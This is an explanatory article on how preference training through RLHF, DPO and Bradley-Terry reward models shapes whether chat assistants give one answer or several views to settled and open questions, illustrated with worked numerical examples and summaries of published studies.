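# How preference training shapes the format of answers to subjective and factual questions

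## Preference training, answer formats and kinds of question

Preference training is a stage in making chat assistants in which developers collect judgements about which of two answers to a prompt is better, then adjust a language model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Assistants trained this way tend to format their answers differently depending on the kind of question. A user who asks for the capital of France gets one name, while a user who asks whether a city should close its centre to cars usually gets a case for, a case against and some remarks on when each is stronger.

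Attributing that difference to preference training requires evidence. In *Position*, a paper on how one model can serve people who disagree, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) suggested that preference training might steer models towards covering several views to the extent that users like such answers. They added that this needed further study.

### From base model to assistant

A base model is a language model trained only to continue text, and nothing in that training marks a question as something to answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, named Bush, gave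 his dates in office and stopped. Both models supplied the fact, but they differed visibly in what they wrote around it and where they ended the response.

The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers gather example answers and train the model to predict them one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The error is calculated as in the original training, but only on the answer, not the prompt. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The SFT set held about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by members of a team of 40 contractors. The model also learns the format of the examples, so SFT can teach it to write numbered lists or two-sided answers before anyone compares answers for preference training.

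Next, the contractors ranked several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts; a ranking of four outputs yields six pairwise comparisons. For borderline cases, OpenAI gave them a rule of thumb, reproduced in *Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), which was to ask which output they would rather receive from an assistant who was trying to help with the task. Raters still had to decide whether helping meant giving a verdict or surveying the positions.

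The resulting label also doesn't establish that the chosen answer is correct because, as Lambert points out, that answer only has to beat the alternatives shown. Both answers may be right, or both wrong. When two answers to a question with a settled answer are equally correct, the rater has to choose on other grounds, such as clarity, length or tone.

The mix of prompts also matters. In the comparison data of Ouyang and colleagues, 45.6 percent of the customer prompts asked for generated text such as a story, 11.2 percent asked for brainstorming (for example, five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career), and 2.6 percent were "closed" question answering. Most of what the raters compared therefore had no single right answer. Ouyang and colleagues also state that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of their labellers and researchers, and they do not claim that it captures human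 values in general.

### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

Forty people cannot grade every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a reward model to stand in for them. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an answer into one number, the score r. The link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

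P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose the reward model scores two answers to the question about cars. Answer A, which sets out the cases for and against a ban, scores 1.5, and answer B, which argues for a ban, scores 0.4. The difference is 1.1, and logistic(1.1) is about 0.75, so the model predicts that raters will choose A in about three comparisons out of four. Scores of 11.5 and 10.4 would give the same prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

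Training minimises a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.29 if the rater chose A and 1.39 if the rater chose B. The higher loss for B leads to a larger adjustment, which raises B's score relative to A's.

The reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, so a two-sided answer can score high after one question and low after another. In principle, preference training can therefore teach a format that varies with the question, but only if raters choose differently on different kinds of question and the reward model learns the difference. If raters favor thorough answers to every kind of question, the reward model will learn to score thoroughness highly regardless of the question.

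### RLHF and DPO

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model that came out of SFT writes answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. InstructGPT used about 31,000 prompts for this step. The quantity that training maximises is

average reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ reference model)

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this movement, so a large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small β lets it move further to increase reward.

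Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same pairs and the same logistic formula but does without a separate reward model. In place of the score r for an answer y it puts

β × log(probability of y under the trained model / probability of y under the reference model)

Training then widens the gap between the chosen and the rejected answer. Lambert notes that, oddly, the probabilities of both answers can fall in practice, with the rejected answer's falling further. Some probability then moves to answers that no rater compared, and how much this matters is poorly understood.

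SFT trains the model to predict each next token of an example response, while preference training grades the whole response and also gives the model something to avoid. Preference training can therefore act directly on length, layout and the number of positions covered, because these are properties of the whole response.

The three-step recipe has since grown. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million SFT examples and about a million preference pairs. It then added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards on about 10,000 prompts, using an automatic check of correctness instead of a reward model. Most popular open preference datasets now contain the judgements of AI models, and Lambert says the balance between human and AI judgements behind the latest commercial models is unknown. These changes make it harder to tell what caused a current assistant's behaviour. For example, an assistant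 that gives one firm answer to a mathematics problem may have learned to do so more from the automatic check than from anybody's preference.

### Three things that "format" can mean

In its plainest sense, format means layout, which includes lists, headings, bold text and length. Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”*, an appendix to the textbook, compares two versions of a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model explaining reinforcement learning from human feedback. The SFT version wrote four paragraphs of prose. The version with added DPO training wrote a longer answer with a numbered list of five points, a bulleted list of applications and a numbered list of challenges, with bold labels throughout. Lambert judges the information in the two to be similar. This is a single example picked to illustrate a point, but it shows why layout needs its own term, since the second answer has far more items and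 still gives one account of the subject.

"Format" can also mean the number of answers in one response. A single-answer response commits to one answer, while a multi-view response sets out several answers, options or positions. A multi-view response can be a plain paragraph ("some economists expect rents to fall, others expect builders to leave"), and a bulleted list can consist of five arguments for the same conclusion. Hedging, by contrast, qualifies an answer or withholds commitment to it, and a heavily hedged response may contain no answer. Ouyang and colleagues listed "long hedging answers to simple questions" among InstructGPT's remaining faults, which describes the answers' length and lack of commitment but not how many views they contained.

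Finally, the same question can produce different responses, because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token and the software draws from those probabilities. To measure how much the responses differ, a researcher has to ask the question many times and compare the results.

The number of views within a response and the variation across responses can move in opposite directions. The table gives an invented example in which a base model and an assistant are each asked five times whether a city should close its centre to cars.

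| Draw | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes, the air would be cleaner | Air and accidents in favour; shop trade and disabled residents against |
| 2 | No, shops would lose trade | The same four points |
| 3 | Yes, there would be fewer accidents | The same four points |
| 4 | A string of unrelated questions | The same four points |
| 5 | No, disabled residents need cars | The same four points |

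Over five samples, the base model gives two responses in favour, two against and one that is useless, while the assistant gives the same response every time. Each base model response contains at most one argument, while the assistant's contains four. Someone who asks once therefore learns more from the assistant, but someone who asks five times and reads every response finds the same four arguments with either model.

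Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, describe a shift of this kind between Llama 2 and its chat version, which more often presents both sides. They argue that most of what the chat version loses is unhelpful material like draw 4. The invented assistant, however, has also lost every answer that takes a side, so a user who wants a recommendation can no longer get one.

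Uniform samples are also compatible with the opposite result. An assistant that replied "Yes, the air would be cleaner" five times would be just as uniform, but much narrower than the base model. If a study reports only a loss of variation, readers cannot tell which of these two assistants it tested.

### From settled questions to open ones

Whether a format suits a question depends on how many acceptable answers the question has and what makes them acceptable. A settled question, such as who was president of the United States in 2006, has one answer that can be checked. Lake and colleagues give the example of a mathematics problem, for which the ideal model returns the single correct answer and a diverse range of wrong answers is no improvement. For such questions, users should want low variation across samples, provided that the answer is right.

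A multi-answer question is a factual question with several correct answers. "Name a Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty, including Mexico and Peru, and anyone can verify them. The request is for one country, so a single-answer response fits it, and a model can correctly name Mexico one time and Peru the next. Naming Mexico every time is also correct, but it would be a problem for a teacher who wanted thirty different quiz questions.

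Open questions lack a settled answer for different reasons. The evidence may be incomplete, as on whether moderate coffee drinking lengthens life. People may share the facts but weigh them differently, as with cars in the city centre. Advice depends on who is asking, since good suggestions for better sleep have to fit the person's working hours as well as the evidence. Other questions are matters of taste. Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different assistants, and asks which is better, a question that readers can't answer by consulting a record.

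"Subjective" and "factual" are best understood as the ends of this range. A sorting into two boxes would put the coffee question under "factual", since there is a truth about it, and would then imply that an assistant should give one confident answer. It would put the sleep question under "subjective", although some advice about sleep is simply wrong. (Finer divisions are possible; one taxonomy of tasks has eight categories.)

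Even datasets of controversial questions can mix subjective and factual ones. Lake and colleagues use ConflictingQA, a set of 434 short yes-or-no questions on controversial topics, and note that the better answer may be "it depends". One of the questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's ark. Many people disagree about this, but the geological evidence settles it, so an even-handed answer would mislead.

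### Overton and distributional pluralism

Much of the later work uses definitions from Sorensen and colleagues. They call an answer correct if someone can conclusively verify it, or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with it. They call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The Overton window of a question x, written W(x), is the set of all its reasonable answers. The term comes from political science, where it means the range of policies the public regards as acceptable at a given time.

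Under Overton pluralism, a single response covers that whole window by including all the reasonable answers. This standard is stricter than presenting multiple views. A response falls short if it gives only two positions when five are reasonable, or if it adds an unreasonable position to look balanced.

Distributional pluralism compares the model with a population. For a given prompt, the model should be as likely to give each answer as a member of the reference population would be. If 60 percent of a country's residents favour closing city centres to cars and 40 percent oppose it, such a model says yes in about 60 draws out of 100 and no in the remaining 40. This too is stricter than the plain measure it resembles. A model that says yes and no equally often varies more across samples, and represents the population worse. (The same paper defines a third form, steerable pluralism, in which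 the model adopts a particular perspective on request.)

The two standards can conflict. A model that gives a balanced overview of opinions every time it is sampled meets the Overton standard but fails the distributional one, unless the population also answers that way. The appropriate standard depends on the use. Someone asking for advice is better served by seeing the range of opinions in one response. A researcher simulating a survey needs short answers in the right proportions. Sorensen and colleagues add that this random variation between responses is undesirable where an operator has to control the model's behaviour tightly, as in customer support.

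Their definition of "reasonable" has two tests joined by "or", so an answer can qualify by being popular even if it fails on evidence. If enough people answer yes to the ark question, for example, "yes" enters the Overton window. The paper allows for further restrictions imposed from above and warns that a badly drawn window leads to false balance. Someone still has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a measurement of Overton pluralism is only as good as that person's list.

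### The question for the evidence

Preference training could produce the observed pattern if raters prefer several views on open questions and one answer on settled ones, since the reward model would learn this preference and the assistant would follow it. Sorensen and colleagues note that people also tend to prefer assertive answers, which would push in the opposite direction. The pattern may instead come from the example answers used in SFT, or from the base model's training text, in which encyclopedias describe disputes and almanacs list capitals.

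To separate these, a study has to compare the same model before and after preference training, on questions from more than one part of the range, and measure layout, views per response and variation across samples separately. A rise in multi-view responses to open questions would not be enough to show that the model had learned to fit the format to the question. If the same training also led the model to survey opinions on settled questions, it would have taught a general habit that suits open questions partly by chance. The evidence therefore has to show how much of the change preference training causes, through which preferences, and whether the resulting format depends on the kind of question or only on the raters' average taste.

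## What the training objective predicts

Preference training maximises an objective, so we can work out what perfect training would produce before looking at any real model. This ideal solution gives each possible response a probability that depends on the rewards, the reference model and β. From these, we can check by hand whether an open question should get a multi-view response.

### The formula for the optimum

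For a single question, the quantity that RLHF maximises can be written out as

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log( p(y) / p_ref(y) )

where p(y) and p_ref(y) are the probabilities of response y under the trained model and the reference model, and both sums run over all responses. Now define a candidate solution,

p*(y) = p_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

in which Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging this definition gives r(y) = β log( p*(y) / p_ref(y) ) + β log Z. If that expression replaces r(y) in J, the terms in p_ref cancel and leave

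J(p) = β log Z − β KL( p ‖ p* )

The first term does not depend on the model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the unique optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives DPO from this known result, so DPO targets the same optimum as RLHF, but more directly.

The constant Z drops out when one compares two responses:

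p*(y1) / p*(y2) = [ p_ref(y1) / p_ref(y2) ] × exp( ( r(y1) − r(y2) ) / β )

The difference in reward is divided by β and then exponentiated, so a small difference can turn into near-certainty. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers two responses that split the raters 51 to 49. With no penalty, the optimal policy always gives the majority's response. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 51 to 49 split means a reward difference of ln(51/49), or about 0.04. If the reference model gives both responses equally often, a penalty with β = 1 reproduces the 51 to 49 split, β = 0.1 widens it to 60 to 40, and β = 0.01 widens it to 98 to 2.

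*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller value, β = 0.001, as common. At that setting, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes a response e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as a rival that was equally probable under the reference model.

Researchers disagree about whether the penalty protects variation across samples. Rafailov and colleagues list "preventing mode-collapse to single high-reward answers" among its purposes. Mode collapse is the concentration of a model's responses on one or a few. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the model cannot collapse because p* assigns every response some probability if the reference model does. The proof is correct, but it only rules out a probability of exactly zero, which a user who samples fifty responses can't tell from one in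 a trillion. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards a single outcome to the maximisation of average reward, and the penalty only counteracts that pressure. How much variation survives then depends on the strength of the penalty relative to the differences in reward.

### Two camps and a two-sided answer

The following example is invented. A model has three possible responses to the question whether a city should close its centre to cars. Response A argues for a ban, response B argues against one, and "both" sets out the two cases. The reference model gives A and B with probability 0.45 each and "both" with probability 0.10, and β is 0.1. (Real responses come in countless wordings, but the formula also holds for groups of wordings if every wording in a group earns the same reward.)

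Suppose that 60 percent of raters rank three responses in the order A, "both", B, and 40 percent rank them in the reverse order. Everyone ranks "both" second, and 60 percent of raters prefer A to "both", "both" to B, and A to B. A 60 percent win rate corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405, but the rewards can't differ by 0.405 in all three pairings. If the reward for A were 0.405 higher than for "both", and the reward for "both" were 0.405 higher than for B, then A would be 0.81 higher than B, and the formula would predict that A beats B 69 percent of the time, not 60.

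The reward model has to settle on a compromise. When each pair comes up equally often, the loss is lowest if every response's predicted wins add up to its observed wins. With rewards d for A, 0 for "both" and −d for B, the condition for A is

logistic(d) + logistic(2d) = 0.6 + 0.6

which gives d = 0.272. (The fitted rewards then predict 57 percent where the responses are neighbours and 63 percent for A against B.) Dividing by β turns 0.272 into 2.72, and the three unnormalised weights are

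- A: 0.45 × exp(2.72) = 6.83
- both: 0.10 × exp(0) = 0.10
- B: 0.45 × exp(−2.72) = 0.03

Dividing each by their sum gives 98.1 percent for A, 1.4 percent for "both" and 0.4 percent for B. The trained model argues for a ban almost every time, although 40 percent of the raters like that response least. The two-sided response is rarer than before training. An even split among the raters would not, by itself, have raised the reward of the two-sided response. If they had split 50 to 50, all three rewards would have been equal and the probabilities would have stayed at 0.45 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for "both".

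Training makes "both" more likely when raters prefer it. Suppose instead that 40 percent of raters rank the responses A, "both", B, another 30 percent rank them B, "both", A, and the remaining 30 percent put "both" first and are indifferent between A and B. More raters have A as their favourite than "both", yet "both" wins 60 percent of its comparisons with A and 70 percent of those with B. A wins 55 percent against B if the indifferent raters divide evenly. With the reward of "both" set to 0, the best-fitting rewards are −0.484 for A and −0.760 for B. The weights are 0.0036 for A, 0.10 for "both" and 0.0002 for B, so the trained model answers "both" 96.3 percent of the time, A 3.4 percent and B 0.2 percent.

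The same formula, reference model and β have therefore produced both a one-sided assistant and an almost uniformly two-sided one. The objective amplifies whichever response wins more comparisons, so it does not dictate a multi-view response on open questions. A change in the preferences of about a third of the raters is enough to change which response wins.

The outcome also depends on β, as the table shows for both sets of raters (percentages rounded).

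| β | 60/40 split: A | both | B | 40/30/30 split: A | both | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 10 | 33 | 47 | 17 | 36 |
| 0.32 | 78 | 7 | 14 | 41 | 41 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 98 | 1 | under 1 | 3 | 96 | under 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

With the 40/30/30 raters, a strong penalty (a large β) leaves A the most common response even though "both" has the higher reward, because the reference model produces A much more often. GX-Chen and colleagues show that two responses are equally likely when the difference in their rewards equals β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. For "both" and A, that means 0.484 = β × ln(0.45/0.10), or β = 0.32. On their account, the real role of β is to determine whether the model favors a better-liked response that the reference model rarely gives or a less-liked one that it gives often. Two developers with identical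 preference data could therefore produce assistants that format the same answer differently if they chose different values of β.

### The same arithmetic on a settled question

The next example uses the question "What is the capital of Australia?" The three responses are Canberra, Sydney, and a two-sided answer that some people say Canberra and others say Sydney. The reference probabilities and β stay the same to keep the results comparable, although most reference models would give Canberra a higher probability.

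Suppose that the raters can look up the answer and that, allowing for some careless clicks, 95 percent rank the responses Canberra, two-sided, Sydney and 5 percent rank them in reverse. With 0.95 in place of 0.6, the same fitting condition gives d = 2.31. Dividing by β gives an exponent of 23.1, which leaves the two-sided response with a probability of about one in 50 billion. The model therefore almost always gives a single answer, as it should for a settled question. The sharpening that overrode the preferences of 40 percent of the raters on the question about cars is welcome here. Rafailov and colleagues describe this use when they say that a model should know about a misconception that half the population holds, but should not assert it in half its answers.

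The formula predicts a direct, correct answer to a factual question only if the raters know the answer. If 60 percent of them believe that Australia's capital is Sydney and rank the responses accordingly, the calculation is the same as for the 60/40 split, and the trained model says Sydney 98.1 percent of the time. If 40 percent favour Sydney, 30 percent favour Canberra, and 30 percent are unsure and prefer the answer that mentions both, the calculation is the same as for the 40/30/30 split, and the model presents a settled fact as disputed 96.3 percent of the time.

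Raters may also not know the answer and judge by how confident a response sounds. Suppose they split evenly between Canberra and Sydney, and 60 percent prefer a confident answer to a two-sided one. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these win rates exactly when both confident answers score 0.405 higher than the two-sided one. After training, Canberra and Sydney each have a probability of 49.9 percent, and the two-sided answer almost disappears. If 60 percent instead prefer the two-sided answer, its probability rises to 86.5 percent. The preference for assertive answers that Sorensen and colleagues mention could therefore shape the format of factual answers wherever raters can't or don't check them, without making the answers more accurate.

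### When several answers are equally good

On a multi-answer question, such as "Name a Spanish-speaking country", two correct answers may well earn the same reward. The exponential in the ratio formula then equals 1, so their relative probability is the same as under the reference model. If the reference model names Mexico fifteen times as often as Peru, so does the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that this holds for every value of β. Wrong answers lose probability, but weakening the penalty does not make Peru more likely relative to Mexico.

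Equal rewards thus preserve an existing imbalance without making it worse. If an assistant is much narrower than its reference model on such a question, either the rewards weren't equal or training went somewhere other than the optimum. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, offers a reason why rewards might differ even between equally good answers. The paper draws on psychological findings that people like what is familiar and easy to process, and proposes that raters favour text that is typical. As a stand-in for typicality it uses the log-probability of the text under the base model, and it writes the reward as

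r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y) + ε

Here r_true is how well the response does the task, α is the weight of the typicality bias, and ε is noise that depends on the question but not on the response. Substituting this into the optimum, the factor exp( α log p_ref(y) / β ) is simply p_ref(y) raised to the power α/β. It combines with the p_ref(y) already there, while ε disappears into the constant:

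p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r_true(y) / β )

Among responses of equal true quality, the last factor is the same for all, so their probabilities are proportional to the reference probabilities raised to the power 1 + α/β. This exponent exceeds 1 whenever α is positive, which shifts probability from less likely responses to more likely ones. As an invented example, suppose the reference model answers Mexico, Spain and Peru with probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 percent, with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. The exponent is 3, and the probabilities become 78, 17 and 5 percent. If β is 0.02 instead, the exponent is 11 and Mexico's probability rises to 99.6 percent.

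Whether the same bias makes multi-view responses more or less common depends on the model that preference training starts from. The question about cars shows this when raters split 50 to 50 and the three responses are treated as fixed texts. If the reference model gives each one-sided answer 45 percent of the time and "both" 10 percent, adding the bias cuts "both" to about half a percent. If SFT has already produced a model that gives "both" 60 percent of the time and each one-sided answer 20 percent, the bias raises "both" to 93 percent. In the second case, any measurement of how often two-sided answers appear would make preference training look like the cause of the habit, although the example answers set its direction. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that whether SFT narrows or widens a model's responses depends on the model and dataset.

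The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. *Verbalized Sampling* takes 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, so that correctness can't explain why one was rated more helpful. It measures each response's typicality by its average log-probability per token under two base models, then uses logistic regression to test whether the more typical response tends to be rated more helpful. The estimated α is 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rises by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in typicality goes from one standard deviation below the mean to one above it. On all 28,283 pairs, with correctness as a control variable, the estimates are 0.46 and 0.49.

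In a supplementary check, five base models assigned the higher probability to the preferred response in roughly 52 to 62 percent of pairs across four preference datasets. GPT-4 rather than people made the judgements in one dataset, so the result for that dataset can't directly reflect human psychology.

The sign of α is better established than its size. Two responses with the same correctness score can still differ in clarity or organisation, and well-organised text is probably more predictable. Some of the 0.57 may therefore reflect a preference for good writing, which belongs in r_true.

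The regression also uses different units from the derivation. It uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the derivation needs the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a difference of 1 in the average is a difference of 100 in the total, so an α of 0.57 on the first scale becomes 0.0057 on the second. The exponent is then 1.06 at β = 0.1, which is hardly any sharpening, but 6.7 at β = 0.001. The published estimate therefore has to be converted before it is used in the formula, and the strength of the effect is still an open question that depends on how weak the penalty is.

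The theory also implies that a model that has collapsed onto its most typical response may still be able to list many answers, because a request for one joke and a request for five have different typical responses. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for several responses with a probability for each, which they argue can recover the variety of the base model. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found no general advantage for this method over a plain instruction to generate all answers. On a set of simple questions, with up to 50 answers allowed, GPT-4o's coverage was 89.8 percent with the plain instruction and 84.3 percent with the probabilities. The comparison suggests that the request for a list accounts for much of the benefit, though it has no bearing on α.

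### Pooled raters as voters

The examples so far pooled raters who wanted different things, and the reward model received no information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context. They prove that reward learning with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by their Borda count, which they define as the average probability that raters prefer a response to the alternatives. (The name comes from a voting rule that awards points for each place in a ranking.) This follows from the fitting condition used above, which matches each response's total predicted wins to its total observed wins, so a response with more wins must have a higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn uniformly at random. It establishes only the order of the rewards, but the optimum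 formula also depends on the gaps between them.

A response can have the highest average win rate and still lose a head-to-head comparison. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that Borda can pass over an option that beats each of the others head to head. For the question about cars, suppose 55 percent of raters rank the responses A, both, B, while 45 percent rank them both, B, A. A 55 percent majority then prefers A to each of the other responses. But every rater prefers "both" to B, which nobody ranks first, and this raises the average win rate of "both" to 72.5 percent, against 55 percent for A. Fitting the rewards gives −0.53 for A and −1.52 for B, with "both" at 0. At β = 0.1, the two-sided response therefore ends at 97.8 percent.

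Preference training can therefore produce multi-view responses without majority support among raters, and the result depends on which alternatives raters see. In practice, developers draw these alternatives from the SFT model, not evenly from all possible formats.

Borda counting doesn't account for how strongly raters prefer one response to another. In the 60/40 example, suppose each rater gets a value of 1 from a response that argues their own side, 0.7 from one that covers both sides, and 0 from one that argues the opposing side. "Both" then has the highest average value, at 0.7, compared with 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, but training almost eliminates it.

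Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value raters place on each response from comparisons alone, however many there are. They also show that the responses are still ranked correctly when individual raters' departures from the average follow the same distribution for every response. That condition is likely to fail on a contested question, because raters disagree sharply about answers that favor A or B and much less about an answer that surveys both.

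Their experiment shows that real reward models combine conflicting criteria. In the HH-RLHF dataset, raters chose the more helpful response in one part of the data and the less harmful one in the other. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to elicit harmful content, where one response complied and the other was safe. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful response higher in 52.4 percent of the pairs, one trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so in 3.7 percent, and one trained on both did so in 25.1 percent. If some raters took "helpful" to mean giving a verdict and others took it to mean surveying positions, their judgements would be mixed in the same way, with no label showing which reading each one followed. The theory's predictions therefore depend partly on measured disagreement between raters, which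 the next section covers.

The voting analogy is limited because an election has a short, fixed list of candidates, while a language model can produce an enormous range of responses, many of them nearly identical.

### Near-copies and the independence assumption

Near-copies cause problems because the Bradley-Terry formula, when extended to choices among three or more responses, assumes the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This means that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, illustrate the problem with guesses at a person's favourite pet. If people are as likely to prefer dogs as cats, then "dog" and "cat" should each get half the choices. Under the formula, adding "feline" gives each of the three options a third, so the share for "dog" falls even though "feline"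 only duplicates "cat".

Xu and colleagues find that ordinary RLHF and DPO avoid the worst of this problem when raters compare two responses at a time, but not when raters choose a favourite from a longer list. To apply their reasoning to formats, suppose that each list contains three similar two-sided answers and one verdict, and that 60 percent of raters want a two-sided answer. Those raters split evenly among the three, so each two-sided answer gets 20 percent of the choices while the verdict gets 40. The verdict's fitted reward is therefore higher by ln 2. At β = 0.1, that difference multiplies the verdict's odds against the two-sided answers by 2^10, or 1,024, even though most raters wanted a two-sided answer.

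Xu and colleagues produced such a reversal in a reward model trained on answers to a factual question, "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to answer with just a no, while GPT-4 tended to add some background. GPT-4 also simulated the raters, instructed to look for an informative answer 70 percent of the time and a concise one 30 percent. After training on 800 queries with one response from each model, the reward model picked the preferred response in about 70 percent of test pairs. When each query instead had one GPT-3.5 response and three from GPT-4, with the same simulated preferences, accuracy fell below 50 percent and the reward model tended to score the short answer higher. The experiment used a single prompt and artificial raters, but it shows that the design of the rating task can determine whether a reward model scores long or short answers to a factual question higher.

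This failure can occur only when the data record just the favourite output. InstructGPT's rankings of several outputs avoid it because the 60 percent who want the near-copies rank all three above the verdict, and that order is kept when the full ranking is split into pairs.

The independence assumption is more harmful in methods meant to preserve the variety of preferences. One such method, inclusive learning, treats the model's log-probabilities as rewards and fits them to the raters' choices. Xu and colleagues imagine that 60 percent of people prefer an idea with ten equivalent wordings and 40 percent prefer an idea with N. The method makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the second, so the first idea's total probability is 15/(15 + N). That is 60 percent when N is 10, as intended, but only 13 percent when N is 100. Since a long message can vary in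 more ways than a short one, Xu and colleagues expect the method to favour longer responses regardless of what people want.

Other proposals change the objective so that its optimum keeps several answers. Xiao and colleagues replace the divergence penalty with a term that rewards variety directly, which makes p*(y) proportional to exp(r(y)). For the 60/40 raters, that gives 43 percent for A, 33 percent for "both" and 25 percent for B. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, the change reduced the divergence between model and reward model from 2.23 to 1.57. This target still differs from the population's distribution of favourites, because "both" gets a third of the responses although nobody ranks it first. GX-Chen and colleagues set a threshold for a good answer and adjust the rewards above it until all good answers are equally likely. If A, B and "both" all pass, each gets a third of the responses.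 *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* divides each reward by the response's current probability, so that at the optimum without a penalty, each response's probability is proportional to its reward.

All of these methods change how responses vary across samples. With them, a model asked the question about cars would argue for a ban in some samples and against it in others, which is closer to distributional pluralism than to Overton pluralism. A user who asks once would still often get only one side, because none of the methods rewards a response for covering more views.

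## What human raters and reward models favour

Whether preference training leads a model to give several views depends on what raters choose when comparing real responses and how closely the reward model reproduces their choices. Researchers can now check both against records of individual ratings, but most of this evidence concerns layout and length rather than the number of answers in a response.

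### Where raters disagree

Public preference datasets used to carry one label per pair, either from a single rater or merged from several ratings. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual ratings behind two datasets. In MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs), four people compared each pair and marked whether the better response was slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs), three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a difference of 1 between two scores as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one.

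A pair of responses counts as divided if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. Raters were divided on 39 percent of the MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of the HelpSteer2 pairs. Agreement between individual raters was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The definition of a divided pair is fairly broad, since it includes pairs where three raters strongly preferred one response and one rater slightly preferred the other. A stricter definition requires at least one rater to have strongly preferred each response. In the held-out test samples, 74 of 500 MultiPref pairs (15 percent) and 69 of 576 HelpSteer2 pairs (12 percent) met the stricter definition.

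The researchers read pairs that raters disagreed on from each dataset and sorted the causes of disagreement into ten categories. A pair can have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
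| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals of different kinds | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |

Sorting the disagreements by cause involves judgement. When three of the authors independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their agreement on the full set of causes was 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other, on the same kind of scale. Still, errors explain only a minority of the disagreements, so most are differences in what people want. Standard reward modelling treats these differences as noise.

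None of the ten causes of disagreement concerns whether to give one view or several. The closest is ambiguous requests, where the two responses may answer different readings of the same prompt. Disagreements about the number of views could also be classified as disagreements about length, since a response that covers more positions is usually longer.

One MultiPref pair shows how hard it is to separate the two. The question is whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists six factors to consider, from style to personal preference, in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Raters disagreed about which was better, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this to length.

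Neither response recommends gold or silver, so the raters could choose the longer or the shorter one but couldn't show that they would have preferred a recommendation. A model trained on this pair could learn something about length and lists, but nothing about whether to commit to an answer.

### Reward models on divided pairs

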